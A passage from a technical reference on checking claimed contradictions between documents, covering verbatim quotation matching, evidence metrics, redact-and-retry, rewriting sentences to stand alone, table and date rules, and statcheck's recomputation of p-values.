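A correct claim can also become wrong before anyone checks it. Semnani and colleagues found that many of the inconsistencies Wikipedia editors had tagged had since been resolved. Outdated tags may account for some of the 131 that Hou and colleagues did not confirm. To avoid the problem, Semnani and colleagues worked from a fixed copy of Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024.

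The checker needs to know when each passage was written and what date it describes. An edit history or version number can show when it was written. A separate record, such as an amended filing, may also contain a later correction.

### The same definition, unit and scope

GPT-5 flagged that the draft of the FIND paper gave the size of the test set as 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. Both counts were accurate, because the larger one included 45 financial reports that the researchers used for a separate analysis. But Lovering and colleagues classed this as a real inconsistency, because the draft used "test set" for both, and the published version changes 420 to 375. A fact that reconciles two statements can explain what the writers meant without making the text consistent. Such a claim is therefore a false alarm only if the checker's job is to establish the facts rather than to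 correct the document.

Definitions raise the same difficulty. Semnani and colleagues count differing definitions or interpretations of a term as a type of inconsistency, and about 35 of the 331 facts are of this type. Some of these pairs might be compatible under the strict definition of contradiction, but an editor may still want to know about them.

In medicine, the relevant differences are often in how researchers conducted their studies. In *Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions in the biomedical literature* (2019), Rosemblat, Fiszman and colleagues looked for study characteristics that could explain why papers seem to disagree. They used SemMedDB, a database of subject-verb-object statements that software has extracted from medical papers. *Towards medical knowmetrics* describes a simple way to find contradictions in such data by flagging pairs of statements with the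 same subject and object but opposite verbs, such as "causes" and "prevents".

The rule uses only those three parts. A drug could prevent seizures at a low dose and cause them at a high one, so two papers reporting opposite effects could both be right. Rosemblat and colleagues concluded that the flagged pairs need further filtering to identify the true contradictions. For a pair like the seizure papers, the checker has to read both methods sections and compare the patients, the dose, the duration and the outcome measured.

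### Asserted or only reported

An author can mention a statement without endorsing it. One paper may set out to test whether a drug prevents strokes, while another finds that it does not. If software reduces the first paper to "drug prevents stroke", the two papers will falsely appear to contradict each other. *Towards medical knowmetrics* describes a remedy in which software labels each extracted statement with its author's degree of commitment, such as "probable", "doubtful", "conditional" or "uncommitted". The first paper's statement about strokes would be labelled "uncommitted".

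If one article says that early historians blamed a fire on arson and another calls the fire an accident, both can be accurate. Semnani and colleagues list differences in scholarly interpretation among the causes of CLAIRE's false alarms.

The checker looks for words such as "alleged", "suspected" or "according to", and for any later passage where the author accepts or rejects the statement. Sometimes the records conflict about what someone said. If one police report records that a witness put an event at 9 p.m. and another records that the same witness put it at 11 p.m. in the same interview, at least one report is wrong about the interview, regardless of when the event took place.

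### Incompatibility and importance

Once the linking assumptions hold, the checker asks whether both statements can be true. This may take arithmetic. In an example from Hou and colleagues about the sinking of the Lusitania, one passage states the number of survivors and the other implies a different number. Subtracting the 1,195 deaths from the 1,959 people aboard gives the implied number, 764. About 36% of the examples in WikiContradict require reasoning of this kind.

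Vague wording can make the judgment a matter of opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged an inconsistency in the FIND draft, which reported a recall of 64% but said that the best models miss "almost half" of the inconsistencies. Lovering and colleagues replied that "almost half" was fair. The objection was reasonable, since the 36% missed is closer to a third than to a half, but "almost half" is loose enough that it is hard to call false.

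A record that omits a detail usually does not contradict one that includes it. A summary can leave out a lawsuit, for example, without implying that there was none. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models tend to flag missing details as inconsistencies, even when told to check only the facts that a summary contains. An omission does matter when the record is supposed to be complete. If a building's log is meant to list every visitor, a missing name conflicts with a report that the person visited, and the checker has to find out how reliably the staff kept the log.

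A real contradiction may still be trivial. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes AI models that audit the tests used to evaluate other AI systems. On one such test, Gemini 3.0 Flash reported 79 problems that were not on the list of known defects, and GPT-5.4 reported 78. The researchers classed only four of Gemini's findings and five of GPT-5.4's as strong inconsistencies, meaning concrete contradictions that would change an answer. The rest included disputes over defensible scientific choices and requests for information the test already supplied. Sorting all the findings took less than an hour because each cited its evidence and most were easy to dismiss.

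How much a contradiction matters depends on what relies on the statement. Financial experts told Lovering and colleagues that even simple inconsistencies can lead to significant monetary penalties, but none of the inconsistencies that GPT-5 found in the computational linguistics papers changed a paper's conclusions. A checker can often determine the importance by looking up which totals, decisions or legal filings use the disputed figure.

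### A worked case: 136 out of 196

The FIND paper appears to contradict itself. According to the abstract, the researchers examined 196 of GPT-5's suggestions on 50 research papers and judged 136 (69.4%) legitimate. A later table gives the precision as 72.1% for 25 papers sampled without regard to known errors and 70.1% for the other 25, whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version.

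Claiming that the three figures contradict each other takes one division. If they are all shares of the same claims, they can't all be right, because the share for the whole group is a weighted average of the shares for the two halves and must lie between 70.1% and 72.1%.

Both passages appear unchanged in the paper's first version, from December 2025, and in the version Lovering and colleagues published in July 2026. Both concern GPT-5 and the same 50 papers, which leaves two likely explanations. The table might average the precision of each paper, so that a paper with one claim counts as much as a paper with ten, or the abstract might leave out some claims.

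The table also gives an average of 4.4 claims per paper for the first half and 3.9 for the second. Multiplying each by 25 and adding the results gives about 208 claims, 12 more than the abstract mentions. Elsewhere, the paper reports that GPT-5 found the known inconsistency in 12 of the 25 corrected papers. The abstract counts only inconsistencies "missed by the original authors", and the original authors had not missed these 12.

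An appendix confirms the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had claimed to find the same contradiction in a draft, and the researchers reprinted its claim and wrote in the caption that the mismatch was intentional. They had excluded the 12 known inconsistencies from the abstract's figures. The caption is on the 17th page of 42.

The arithmetic can be checked exactly. The table's figures are rounded, but only one set of whole numbers fits them:

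| | Judged legitimate | All claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers without a known error | 80 | 111 | 72.1% |
| Papers with a known error | 68 | 97 | 70.1% |
| Both halves | 148 | 208 | 71.2% |
| Both halves, without the 12 known errors | 136 | 196 | 69.4% |

Without the 12 known errors, the share for the second half falls to 56 out of 85, or 65.9%, and the abstract's 69.4% lies between the shares for the two halves, as it should. The published paper therefore shows that the claimed contradiction is a false alarm. The figures differ because of their scope, not because of averaging by paper.

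One sentence in the section that introduces the table could have led a checker to reject the correct explanation. It describes the section as examining predictions "unmatched to expected inconsistencies", which suggests that the table leaves out the known errors. Someone who read only the abstract and the table would have had no way to dismiss the claim.

### What a confirmed contradiction leaves open

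A confirmed contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but it usually doesn't show which one. Another table in the FIND draft listed Gemini 2.5 Flash as taking 6 hours for 420 documents and 2.1 minutes per document. Six hours divided by 420 is about 0.9 minutes, so at least one of the three figures had to be wrong. The published table keeps the 6 hours and changes the time per document to 0.9 minutes. It gives 2.1 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one row below, so the error may have come from copying the wrong row. Someone with only the draft could have changed 6 hours to 15, which would have made the figures agree but left the table wrong.

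Kensho notes that many corrections would remove an inconsistency, so choosing the right one requires information from outside the document. Occasionally a checker can infer from the numbers which record is probably wrong. On a web page about FIND, Lovering and colleagues say that their precision figure of 53% counts only exact matches to the planted errors, but the paper says that it counts every answer that experts judged to be a real inconsistency. The web page is probably wrong, because GPT-5 gave an average of 2.6 answers per document and each document had one planted error, so exact matches could hardly exceed 38% of answers.

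A contradiction between two accounts by the same person doesn't show that the person lied. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility in legal decisions, cites a 2005 study of Swedish Migration Board officials, whose most common rule of thumb for judging asylum claims was to look for contradictions between accounts of persecution given on different occasions.

Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested the assumption behind this rule in a study published in the BMJ in 2002. They interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about a traumatic event and a non-traumatic one. The refugees had come to the UK through a resettlement program without having to apply for asylum, so they had no motive to deceive. All 39 changed some of their answers. Peripheral details changed more than the central events, especially in memories of trauma. Discrepancies were more common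 among people who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and a longer gap between interviews. The officials' rule may therefore count most heavily against the most traumatized applicants.

The study shows that contradictions are common in honest accounts. It had no comparison group of liars, so it can't show whether they contradict themselves more often. An article from ISTSS, a professional society for the study of trauma, describes similar results for 59 Gulf War veterans. They completed a checklist of 19 wartime experiences one month after their return and again after two years, and 52 of them changed at least one answer. The answer that changed most often was about whether they had faced an extreme threat to their personal safety, which 36% answered differently the second time. As many changed from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes".

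## Exact quotations and what matching them proves

The first step in checking a claim, confirming that both passages exist, is easy to automate if the claim contains verbatim quotations, meaning text copied character for character from the records. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks the model to name two records, copy a quotation from each and describe the conflict.
2. A program searches for each quotation in the record it should come from.
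3. If the program finds both, it stores where each one starts and ends, so that a checker can go straight to the passages.
4. If either quotation is missing, the program rejects the claim or marks it as unverified.

Suppose a model reports that a delivery log and an invoice disagree about a date, and quotes "delivered 14 May" from the log. If those words aren't in the log, a program can reject the claim before anyone spends time on it.

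### Why systems ask for quotations and not positions

A model could instead report that a passage runs from, say, character 2,140 to character 2,198. But a token often contains several letters, so models have no direct way to count characters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a text of 200 to 500 words and two positions, and asked for the exact characters between them. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. This task is the reverse of reporting a known passage's position, but both require counting characters. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may do better.

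Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared quotations with two alternatives. In the first, the model copies out the whole text and marks the relevant parts. This was the most robust method in their tests, but to mark two sentences in a typical FIND document, the model would have to write about 35,000 tokens. The second is to number the text beforehand, so that the model can copy a number instead of counting. This suits database rows, which often already have identifiers, but the researchers warn that numbers scattered through prose may make it harder for a model to process.

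Models don't always copy quotations exactly. Semin and colleagues note that they tend to correct typos, capitalization and even factual errors. This is a particular problem for finding contradictions, since the error may be what the claim is about. Still, recent models generally copy well. In *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, every model copied at least 95% of its quotations verbatim, and a more forgiving search found all but 0.4% of even the worst model's quotations.

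### From exact to approximate matching

GopherCite was an early system of this kind. It answered questions and gave a quotation as evidence for each answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how a program confirmed that each quotation was verbatim and people judged whether it supported the answer. The developers trained a second model to predict these judgments, and GopherCite used the predictions to choose its best answer or decline to answer.

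Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a slightly looser search. In their experiments, two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. A program converted the quotations and the story to lowercase, removed the punctuation and searched the story for each quotation. It marked each one as verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones. The debater defending the wrong answer could also use this tool, so a verified quotation could still be part of a misleading argument.

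Guan's news summarizer, described earlier, locates quotations in three stages:

1. It searches the article for the exact quotation.
2. If that fails, it removes differences in case, spacing and punctuation, then looks for the most similar stretch of text. It accepts this stretch if the similarity is at least 0.85.
3. It converts the result to a position in the original article.

The similarity score depends on how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn the quotation into the passage:

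similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (length of quotation + length of passage)

With Claude Opus 4.8, 88% of quotations matched exactly and the second stage matched another 9%, for a total of 97%. The system dropped the remaining 3%. With Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, the total was about 90%. A claim of contradiction needs two quotations, so if failures are independent, both would match in about 94% of claims with Opus and 81% with Llama.

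Approximate matching is riskier for contradictions than for summaries. The part of FIND's free-cash sentence that contains the figure is 59 characters long. If a model miscopied one digit, the error would count as one deletion and one insertion, giving a similarity of 1 − 2/118, or about 0.98. A 60-character quotation that left out the word "not" would score at least 0.93. Both mistakes would pass a threshold of 0.85, and either could create a contradiction that isn't in the records. A system that looks for contradictions should therefore require numbers and negations to match exactly. It should also show the checker the record's own text instead of the model's copy.

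Semin and colleagues built a tool called LogitMatch that can also prevent misquotation altogether. Once a model begins a quotation, it can only continue with the text that comes next in the record or end the quotation. This requires control over how the model generates text, so it works with models that people run themselves. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) reports that with a similar restriction, only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model didn't finish its answer. Without the restriction, the same prompts produced wrong text 34.6% of the time.

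Preventing a model from inventing quotations doesn't ensure that it chooses the right passage. It may also remove a useful warning sign, since a quotation that doesn't match the source can reveal that the model made up its evidence. The model may instead attach a real but irrelevant quotation to the same false claim.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the quoted words are in the stored copy of the record, but not that they mean what the claim says they mean. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a pipeline that collected facts about plants and animals, each with a quotation. A program found 90.1% of 5.4 million quotations in the source text, but the paper cautions that a match doesn't show that the quotation supports the recorded fact or that the fact is correct.

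A model can quote its source exactly for nearly every statement and still leave many of those statements without full support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions using four clinical guidelines, with a quotation for every factual statement. Claude Opus 5 provided verbatim quotations for 98% of its statements, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98% and 75.6%. Another model judged whether the quotations supported the statements, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

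The quotations were nearly always relevant, but they usually lacked a detail that the statement included. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's statements with full support rose to 85.1%. So in most cases the model had quoted too little of the guideline rather than invented facts.

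The quotations given to support a claim of contradiction may leave out the detail that makes the two records conflict. For example, a model might claim that two reports give different revenue for 2023, but quote only the two amounts. Both quotations would match the reports even if one amount were for 2022. Asking for quotations that cover every point should help, and it improved most models' results in the medical test, though a gap remained.

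### Five ways a matched quotation can mislead

Guan lists five kinds of error that can remain even when every statement comes with a located quotation. The table restates them for claims of contradiction, using invented examples. The rates come from tests on news articles.

| Error | Example in a claim of contradiction | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading the passage | The record says "up to 40 people", but the claim treats this as exactly 40 | 10% of statements |
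| Filling in a wrong detail | The record says "she resigned in March", and the claim names the wrong woman | 12% of statements |
| Finding the wrong occurrence | The quoted words appear twice, and the program points to the wrong place | 4% of quotations |
| Merging different statements | The claim counts a planned opening date as agreeing with an actual one | 10% of merged pairs |
| Misjudging the relationship | An NLI model calls two compatible statements contradictory | 19% of contradiction verdicts |

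The second error arises because the system rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, replacing words such as "she" with a name. The quotation stays unchanged, so a checker can compare it with the rewritten statement. Better matching could prevent only the third error, because the others can occur even when the program finds the right passage.

A contradiction involves two statements, so it is more likely to contain one of these errors than a single statement is. If 10% of statements misrepresent their quotations, and the errors are independent, 19% of pairs will contain at least one such statement. A filter that removed poorly supported statements lowered the individual rate to 6%, which would still affect 12% of pairs. The share is probably higher among claims of contradiction, because misreading a quotation can create a false conflict.

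### Selective quotation

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead if it leaves out the surrounding text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. The study sampled passages that two of these systems had copied from web pages and tested whether the full page supported each one. The full page did not support 3.8% of the passages from one system and 6.4% from the other, because the copied text had lost necessary context.

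Those rates are low, but a search for contradictions tends to pick out such passages, as it did with policy rules quoted without their exceptions.

Models also leave out text in the middle of a quotation. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, found that a model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and skipped the text between them. This can be a legitimate way to quote a law, but a simple search would flag the quotation as invented. *GRACE* therefore has a separate category, "assembled", for quotations whose pieces all appear in the law.

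For claims of contradiction, a program could accept quotations joined from separate pieces of a record but show the checker the words left out. Suppose a policy says that staff may work from home, if their manager approves, on Fridays. A quotation that leaves out the condition would seem to contradict another policy that requires approval. The program can easily find the missing words once it has located the pieces on either side.

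### Repeated strings, scans and tables

Short quotations often appear more than once in a record. *BAIT* first chooses an occurrence that the model hasn't already used, then one that overlaps the correct answer, and otherwise the first in the text. The second step works only in a test where the answers are known. Asking the model to identify which occurrence it means would again require it to count. A simpler remedy is to reject any quotation that appears more than once and ask the model for a longer one.

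A match also depends on how the computer stores the record. If scanning software misreads $500 as $600, a model can copy the wrong amount and the quotation will match. The resulting contradiction exists in the stored text but not on the paper, so the checker has to look at the scanned image. A genuine quotation can also fail to match. If the software reads "Invoice" as "lnvoice", with a lowercase L, a model may correct the word as it copies, and an exact search won't find the quotation.

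Formatting causes similar failures. In the pipeline that collected facts about plants and animals, the database added a backslash before each quotation mark, so the program could not find quoted passages that contained these marks. For this reason, among others, the paper treats the 90.1% match rate as a lower bound.

Quoting only a number from a table leaves out its row label, column heading and unit. A useful claim would also quote these, or give the row and column. A program could then retrieve the right cell with its headings, even when the same number appears elsewhere.

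### When there is nothing to quote

Some contradictions depend on something that is missing. Of the 375 errors planted in FIND's test documents, 108 were structural, a category that includes expected information that is missing. Suppose a contract says that Appendix C lists the subcontractors, but there is no Appendix C. The AI can quote the sentence that refers to the list but has no passage to quote that shows the list is missing.

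A program can search for "Appendix C" and find no such heading, but the list might appear under another title. At best, the system can quote the words that suggest the list should exist and state which records and terms it searched. The checker can then repeat or widen the search.

Other errors involve only one passage. In a company filing from FIND, one sentence lists revenue under short-term liabilities even though the company expects to recognize it more than a year later. This conflicts with accounting rules that the filing doesn't state, so Lovering and colleagues give that sentence as the only evidence. A program that required two quotations would wrongly reject a claim that identified this error.

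### Scoring the evidence

A model may detect that a document contradicts itself but quote the wrong sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, measure this separately from whether the model gives the right yes-or-no answer. Let E be the set of sentences that make up the true evidence, and Ê the set that the model quotes. Then:

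- evidence hit = 1 if E ⊆ Ê, and 0 otherwise
- evidence precision = |E ∩ Ê| / |Ê|
- evidence recall = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

The vertical bars mean the number of sentences in a set. Suppose a report has 40 sentences, and sentence 7 contradicts sentence 31. Four possible answers would score as follows:

| Sentences quoted | Evidence hit | Evidence precision | Evidence recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
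| 7 and 12 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7, 12 and 31 | 1 | 67% | 100% |
| All 40 | 1 | 5% | 100% |

Earlier work used only evidence hit. A model could get a perfect score by quoting the whole report, which must include the two sentences that matter, but the checker would then have to do the entire search again. Precision penalizes this answer, but on its own it would reward a model for quoting only sentence 7, which gives the checker half of the contradiction.

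### Redact-and-retry

Tan and colleagues also propose a way to find evidence a model misses on its first reading. The model reads a document and quotes any sentences that contradict each other. A program deletes those sentences and gives the model the rest, and this repeats until the model reports no more contradictions. The program then combines all the quoted sentences into one list. In an optional last step, the model reviews the list and keeps only the sentences it still considers inconsistent, but it must keep at least one.

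The researchers tested this on ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles. In it, 449 documents each have one sentence labeled as inconsistent. The researchers also joined these documents in pairs to make longer ones with two labeled sentences. The table gives GPT-4o's results on the inconsistent documents it correctly flagged.

| Method | Evidence hit, single documents | Evidence precision, single documents | Evidence hit, joined documents | Evidence recall, joined documents |
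| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | 70.3% | 34.9% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Redact-and-retry | 83.1% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 65.7% |
| Redact-and-retry with review | 75.7% | 38.3% | 6.1% | 43.2% |

The precision figures understate how accurately models identify contradictory sentences. The model is told to quote all the sentences that contradict each other, but the answer key for a single document contains only one. A model that correctly quotes both sides of the contradiction would therefore get 50% precision.

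The joined documents show the main advantage of retrying. With one prompt, GPT-4o quoted an average of two sentences, probably the two sides of one contradiction, and never found both labeled sentences. Redact-and-retry found both in 40% of cases, but the final review cut this to 6.1%. Tan and colleagues prefer the version with the review because it best balances finding evidence and keeping the list short. However, the review discards most of what the retries gained, which is a problem for someone who needs every contradiction in a document.

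The combined list is also awkward to check because it doesn't show which sentences contradict which. Without the review, GPT-4o quoted about eight sentences per joined document, which form 28 possible pairs. Keeping each round's results separate would avoid this problem.

Deleting sentences can also hide contradictions. If one sentence conflicts with two others and the model detects only one conflict, deleting the shared sentence makes the other impossible to find. The deletion step also uses approximate matching, so it may remove a similar sentence that the model didn't quote. Retrying doesn't reduce false alarms, because the first round determines whether the document counts as inconsistent. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 39.9% of the consistent documents.

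### Whether shorter citations are worse

Requiring short citations may lead models to choose worse evidence, even though short quotations seem easier to check than long ones. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models answer questions, citing chunks by number. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality, measured as an F1 score, was usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences. Compared with the smallest chunks available, the best size raised the score by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Answer accuracy barely changed.

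Part of the difference arises because sentences often depend on their neighbors. In one example, a model cited a sentence that named a person, Alberic III, but the family relationship it needed to prove was in the sentences that followed. Models also often found the right part of a document but not the exact sentence. When they cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant.

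The scoring may exaggerate the effect because a chunk counts as relevant if any sentence in it is, which favors larger chunks. Wang and colleagues respond that evidence recall doesn't have this bias and was also usually best below the largest chunk size. That shows very large chunks are not ideal, but the scoring could still account for some of the improvement over single sentences. The models also cited numbered chunks instead of copying quotations, and the researchers did not measure how long people took to check the results.

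A system can avoid some of this tradeoff by matching a short quotation exactly, then showing the checker the whole paragraph with the quotation highlighted. The checker can then read the neighboring sentences without the model having to copy them, but still wouldn't see an exception in another section.

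## Written-out assumptions and checks that a program can run

Even when two passages are quoted exactly, whether they conflict usually depends on linking assumptions, such as that both concern the same delivery. A model that reports a contradiction relies on these assumptions even if it doesn't state them. If it writes them down, the checker can test each one without first working out what they were. Some are regular enough for a program to test.

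### A form for the claim

The form below is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. It has a field for each thing a checker would otherwise have to reconstruct. In the invented example, a company's delivery log and an email from its office manager seem to disagree about when some chairs arrived.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quotation from the delivery log | "PO 4471, 40 chairs, received 12 May 2026, dock 2" |
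| Quotation from the email, sent 19 May 2026 | "The chairs for order 4471 only got here yesterday." |
| Entity | The 40 chairs on order 4471 |
| Attribute | Date of arrival |
| Time | A single delivery in May 2026 |
| Values | 12 May (stated) and 18 May (worked out from "yesterday") |
| Assumptions | "PO 4471" and "order 4471" are the same order. All the chairs came at once. "Received" and "got here" refer to the same event. The manager wrote the sentence on 19 May. |
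| Reconciling facts searched for | Another log entry for order 4471: none in May. An earlier email containing the same sentence: none. A record of when the chairs left the dock: not searched. |

A program can find both quotations, confirm that 18 May is the day before 19 May, and confirm that the two values differ. The assumptions need more thought, and the one most likely to be wrong is that "received" and "got here" refer to the same event. A driver may have left the chairs at the loading dock on 12 May, and someone may have brought them up to the office on 18 May, in which case both records would be right. The last field shows that nobody has looked into this, so the checker can start there.

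A model can still fill in the form badly. It may list the obvious assumptions and leave out the one that is false, or report searches it never made. Software can prevent invented searches by filling in the search field from its own query log, but it has no similar way to detect a missing assumption.

The closest tested design is Xie and colleagues' system, which had to justify each claim in writing. Its precision was far higher than that of a model simply asked to find inconsistencies in the same groups of rules, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from writing out the reasons.

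### How much evidence is enough

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 short claims based on Wikipedia. Annotators labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they also selected the sentences that justified the verdict. A claim can have several sets of evidence, each sufficient on its own to justify the verdict.

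A system has to return a label and a set of sentences, Ê. Its FEVER score on a supported or refuted claim is:

1, if the label is right and E ⊆ Ê for at least one sufficient set E
0, otherwise

A correct label with only half of the necessary evidence scores zero. If the correct label is "not enough info", no evidence is required. The overall score is the average across all claims.

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) compared systems from 23 teams. The best one gave the right label for 68.2% of claims and had a FEVER score of 64.2%, so about one in 17 of its right labels lacked sufficient evidence. The organizers' own simple system scored 48.8% and 27.5%. Newer models would do better on both measures, but the gap between the two shows how often a system can give the right label without justifying it.

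About 17% of the claims in FEVER need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12% need sentences from more than one page. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, give the example of a claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes two sentences, one that attributes the album to the band Forevermore and one that says Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. Likewise, if the email had mentioned "the chairs" without an order number, the claim would need a third quotation, perhaps from the purchase order, to connect them to order 4471.

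Even a relevant sentence may not be enough to refute a claim. FEVER's annotators were instructed not to treat "Shakira is a Colombian singer" as refuting "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough. The guidelines also set a stricter standard for refuting a claim than for supporting it.

People find this rule hard to follow. Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 examples and found mistakes in about 9% of them. Only four had the wrong label. Most of the others had the right label but insufficient evidence, probably because the annotators had filled the gap from their own knowledge.

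Annotators also missed evidence. After the competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. They found that 87 of the claims labeled "not enough info" should have been "supported" or "refuted". An entry of "none found" in the last field of the claim form is therefore much weaker evidence than a quotation.

### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

To compare a sentence from an email with a row in a log, a system first has to replace words such as "yesterday" and "she" with what they refer to. Researchers call this decontextualization, which means rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own but keeps its original meaning. A mistake at this step can make records that agree appear to contradict each other.

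Suppose the office manager wrote the sentence about the chairs on 13 May and forwarded it to the supplier on 19 May. "Yesterday" then means 12 May, which matches the log. A model that counts back from the forwarding date would write "The chairs arrived on 18 May" and report a contradiction. Pronouns can cause the same kind of error. In "Lee told Park that she had signed the contract", "she" could mean Lee or Park. A model that rewrites the sentence as "Park signed the contract" may find a conflict with a signature page bearing Lee's name.

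In both cases the quotation matches its record exactly, and only the rewritten version is wrong. This is why Guan stores the two in separate fields and checks them separately. The claim form does the same with dates, with "yesterday" in the quotation and 18 May among the values.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, studied how much context a rewritten sentence should include. If "she" becomes "Ann Jansson", the sentence may still match evidence about a different Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" helps to identify her. Adding her date of birth and her club as well makes the sentence harder to verify, because few documents mention all of these details. The researchers therefore recommend the version that the largest number of documents can support, out of those that identify the right person. In symbols, if M is the set of adequate rewrites and ℰ(m) is the set of documents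 that fully support rewrite m, the best choice is:

argmax |ℰ(m)|, for m in M

To measure the harm of adding too much detail, they took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and had a model rewrite the facts in them. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". They then generated articles that supported the original fact but left out an added detail, in this case that the album was a compilation. Needless additions turned 9.6% of the claims from supported to unsupported with a simple prompt, and 1.7% with a more restrictive one.

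The experiment measured lost support. Extra details could also cause false contradictions, which it did not measure. If another record called the album a live recording, a system might report that the two records conflict over the release, even if both date it to 2018.

Adding too little context to a claim also causes errors. Gunjal and Durrett tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share their names with others. An automatic checker gave the right verdict, based on evidence about the right person, for 68.7% of the original claims and for 73% to 76% of those rewritten to add context. Their own method starts by prompting the model to identify whether several people share the name. That may work for people on Wikipedia, but a model is unlikely to detect that a company employs two people called J. Smith unless the system searches the staff list.

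Rewriting can also prevent false alarms. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scientific papers accurately describe the sources they cite. A citing sentence often mixes the source's findings with the writer's own comments, so a model may wrongly report an error because those comments aren't in the source. The researchers had a model remove everything the citation wasn't meant to support and begin the rest with "The study". Together with a new method of retrieving evidence, this raised the average F1 score by 12% for smaller language models and 10% for generative ones. Most of the improvement came from finding better evidence, and much less from giving the final judge a clearer sentence.

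### Sums, dates and database rules

Some contradictions follow from a rule that a person can write down and a program can then apply to millions of records without misreading any wording. The rule takes the place of the background knowledge, K, in the formula from Ritter and colleagues.

The simplest rule is that the parts of a table add up to its total. The school enrollment table from FIND breaks this rule by 53 pupils, and rounding can't explain the difference. In other tables, a program has to allow for rounding. If a writer rounds n parts and their total to whole numbers, the sum of the printed parts can differ from the printed total by up to (n + 1)/2, so three shares of 33% can correctly appear above a total of 100%. In some tables, the rows may also correctly add up to more than the total because one person appears in two rows.

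Events often have a necessary order, since a patient can't leave a hospital before arriving and a plane can't land before it takes off. But a flight can leave Tokyo on Monday afternoon and land in Los Angeles on Monday morning, because each airport records its local time. A program that compared the two times without converting them to the same time zone would wrongly report a contradiction. It could also misread 03/04/2026, which means March 4 in the United States and 3 April in Britain.

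In a database, a rule can cover any two rows. For example, a company might require that each employee number has only one date of birth:

for all rows r and s, if r.number = s.number, then r.birth_date = s.birth_date

Database designers call a rule such as "each employee number has only one birth date" a functional dependency. A program can sort the rows by employee number and compare only those with the same number, so it doesn't have to compare every pair in a large archive. Suppose one row says employee 3056 was born on 1984-02-11 and another says 1984-11-02. These rows break the rule, probably because someone swapped the day and the month.

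Someone still has to confirm that the rule applies. If the company reuses former employees' numbers, the two rows may describe different people and both may be correct. A rule that each employee has only one office would fail more often, because people change offices, so it would need to compare only rows that cover the same date.

### Recomputing published statistics

The best-studied program of this kind is statcheck, which looks for contradictions within scientific papers. Many papers, especially in psychology, report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the amount of data) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this is below .05. The first two numbers determine the third, so a program can recompute it. For a *t*-test, the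 usual formula is:

p = 2 × P(T ≥ |t|)

statcheck recomputes the p-value from the reported *t* value, using the *t* distribution with the reported degrees of freedom. Its manual gives the example "t(48) = 1.02, p < .05". The recomputed p-value is .31, so the reported degrees of freedom, *t* value and p-value can't all be right.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency, where the reported and recomputed p-values fall on opposite sides of .05. Of the individual results, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

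Before it flags a result, statcheck looks for two reconciling facts:

- **Rounding.** "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" seems wrong, because the recomputed value is .055. But 2.0 could stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613. Some of these are below .05, so statcheck accepts the result.
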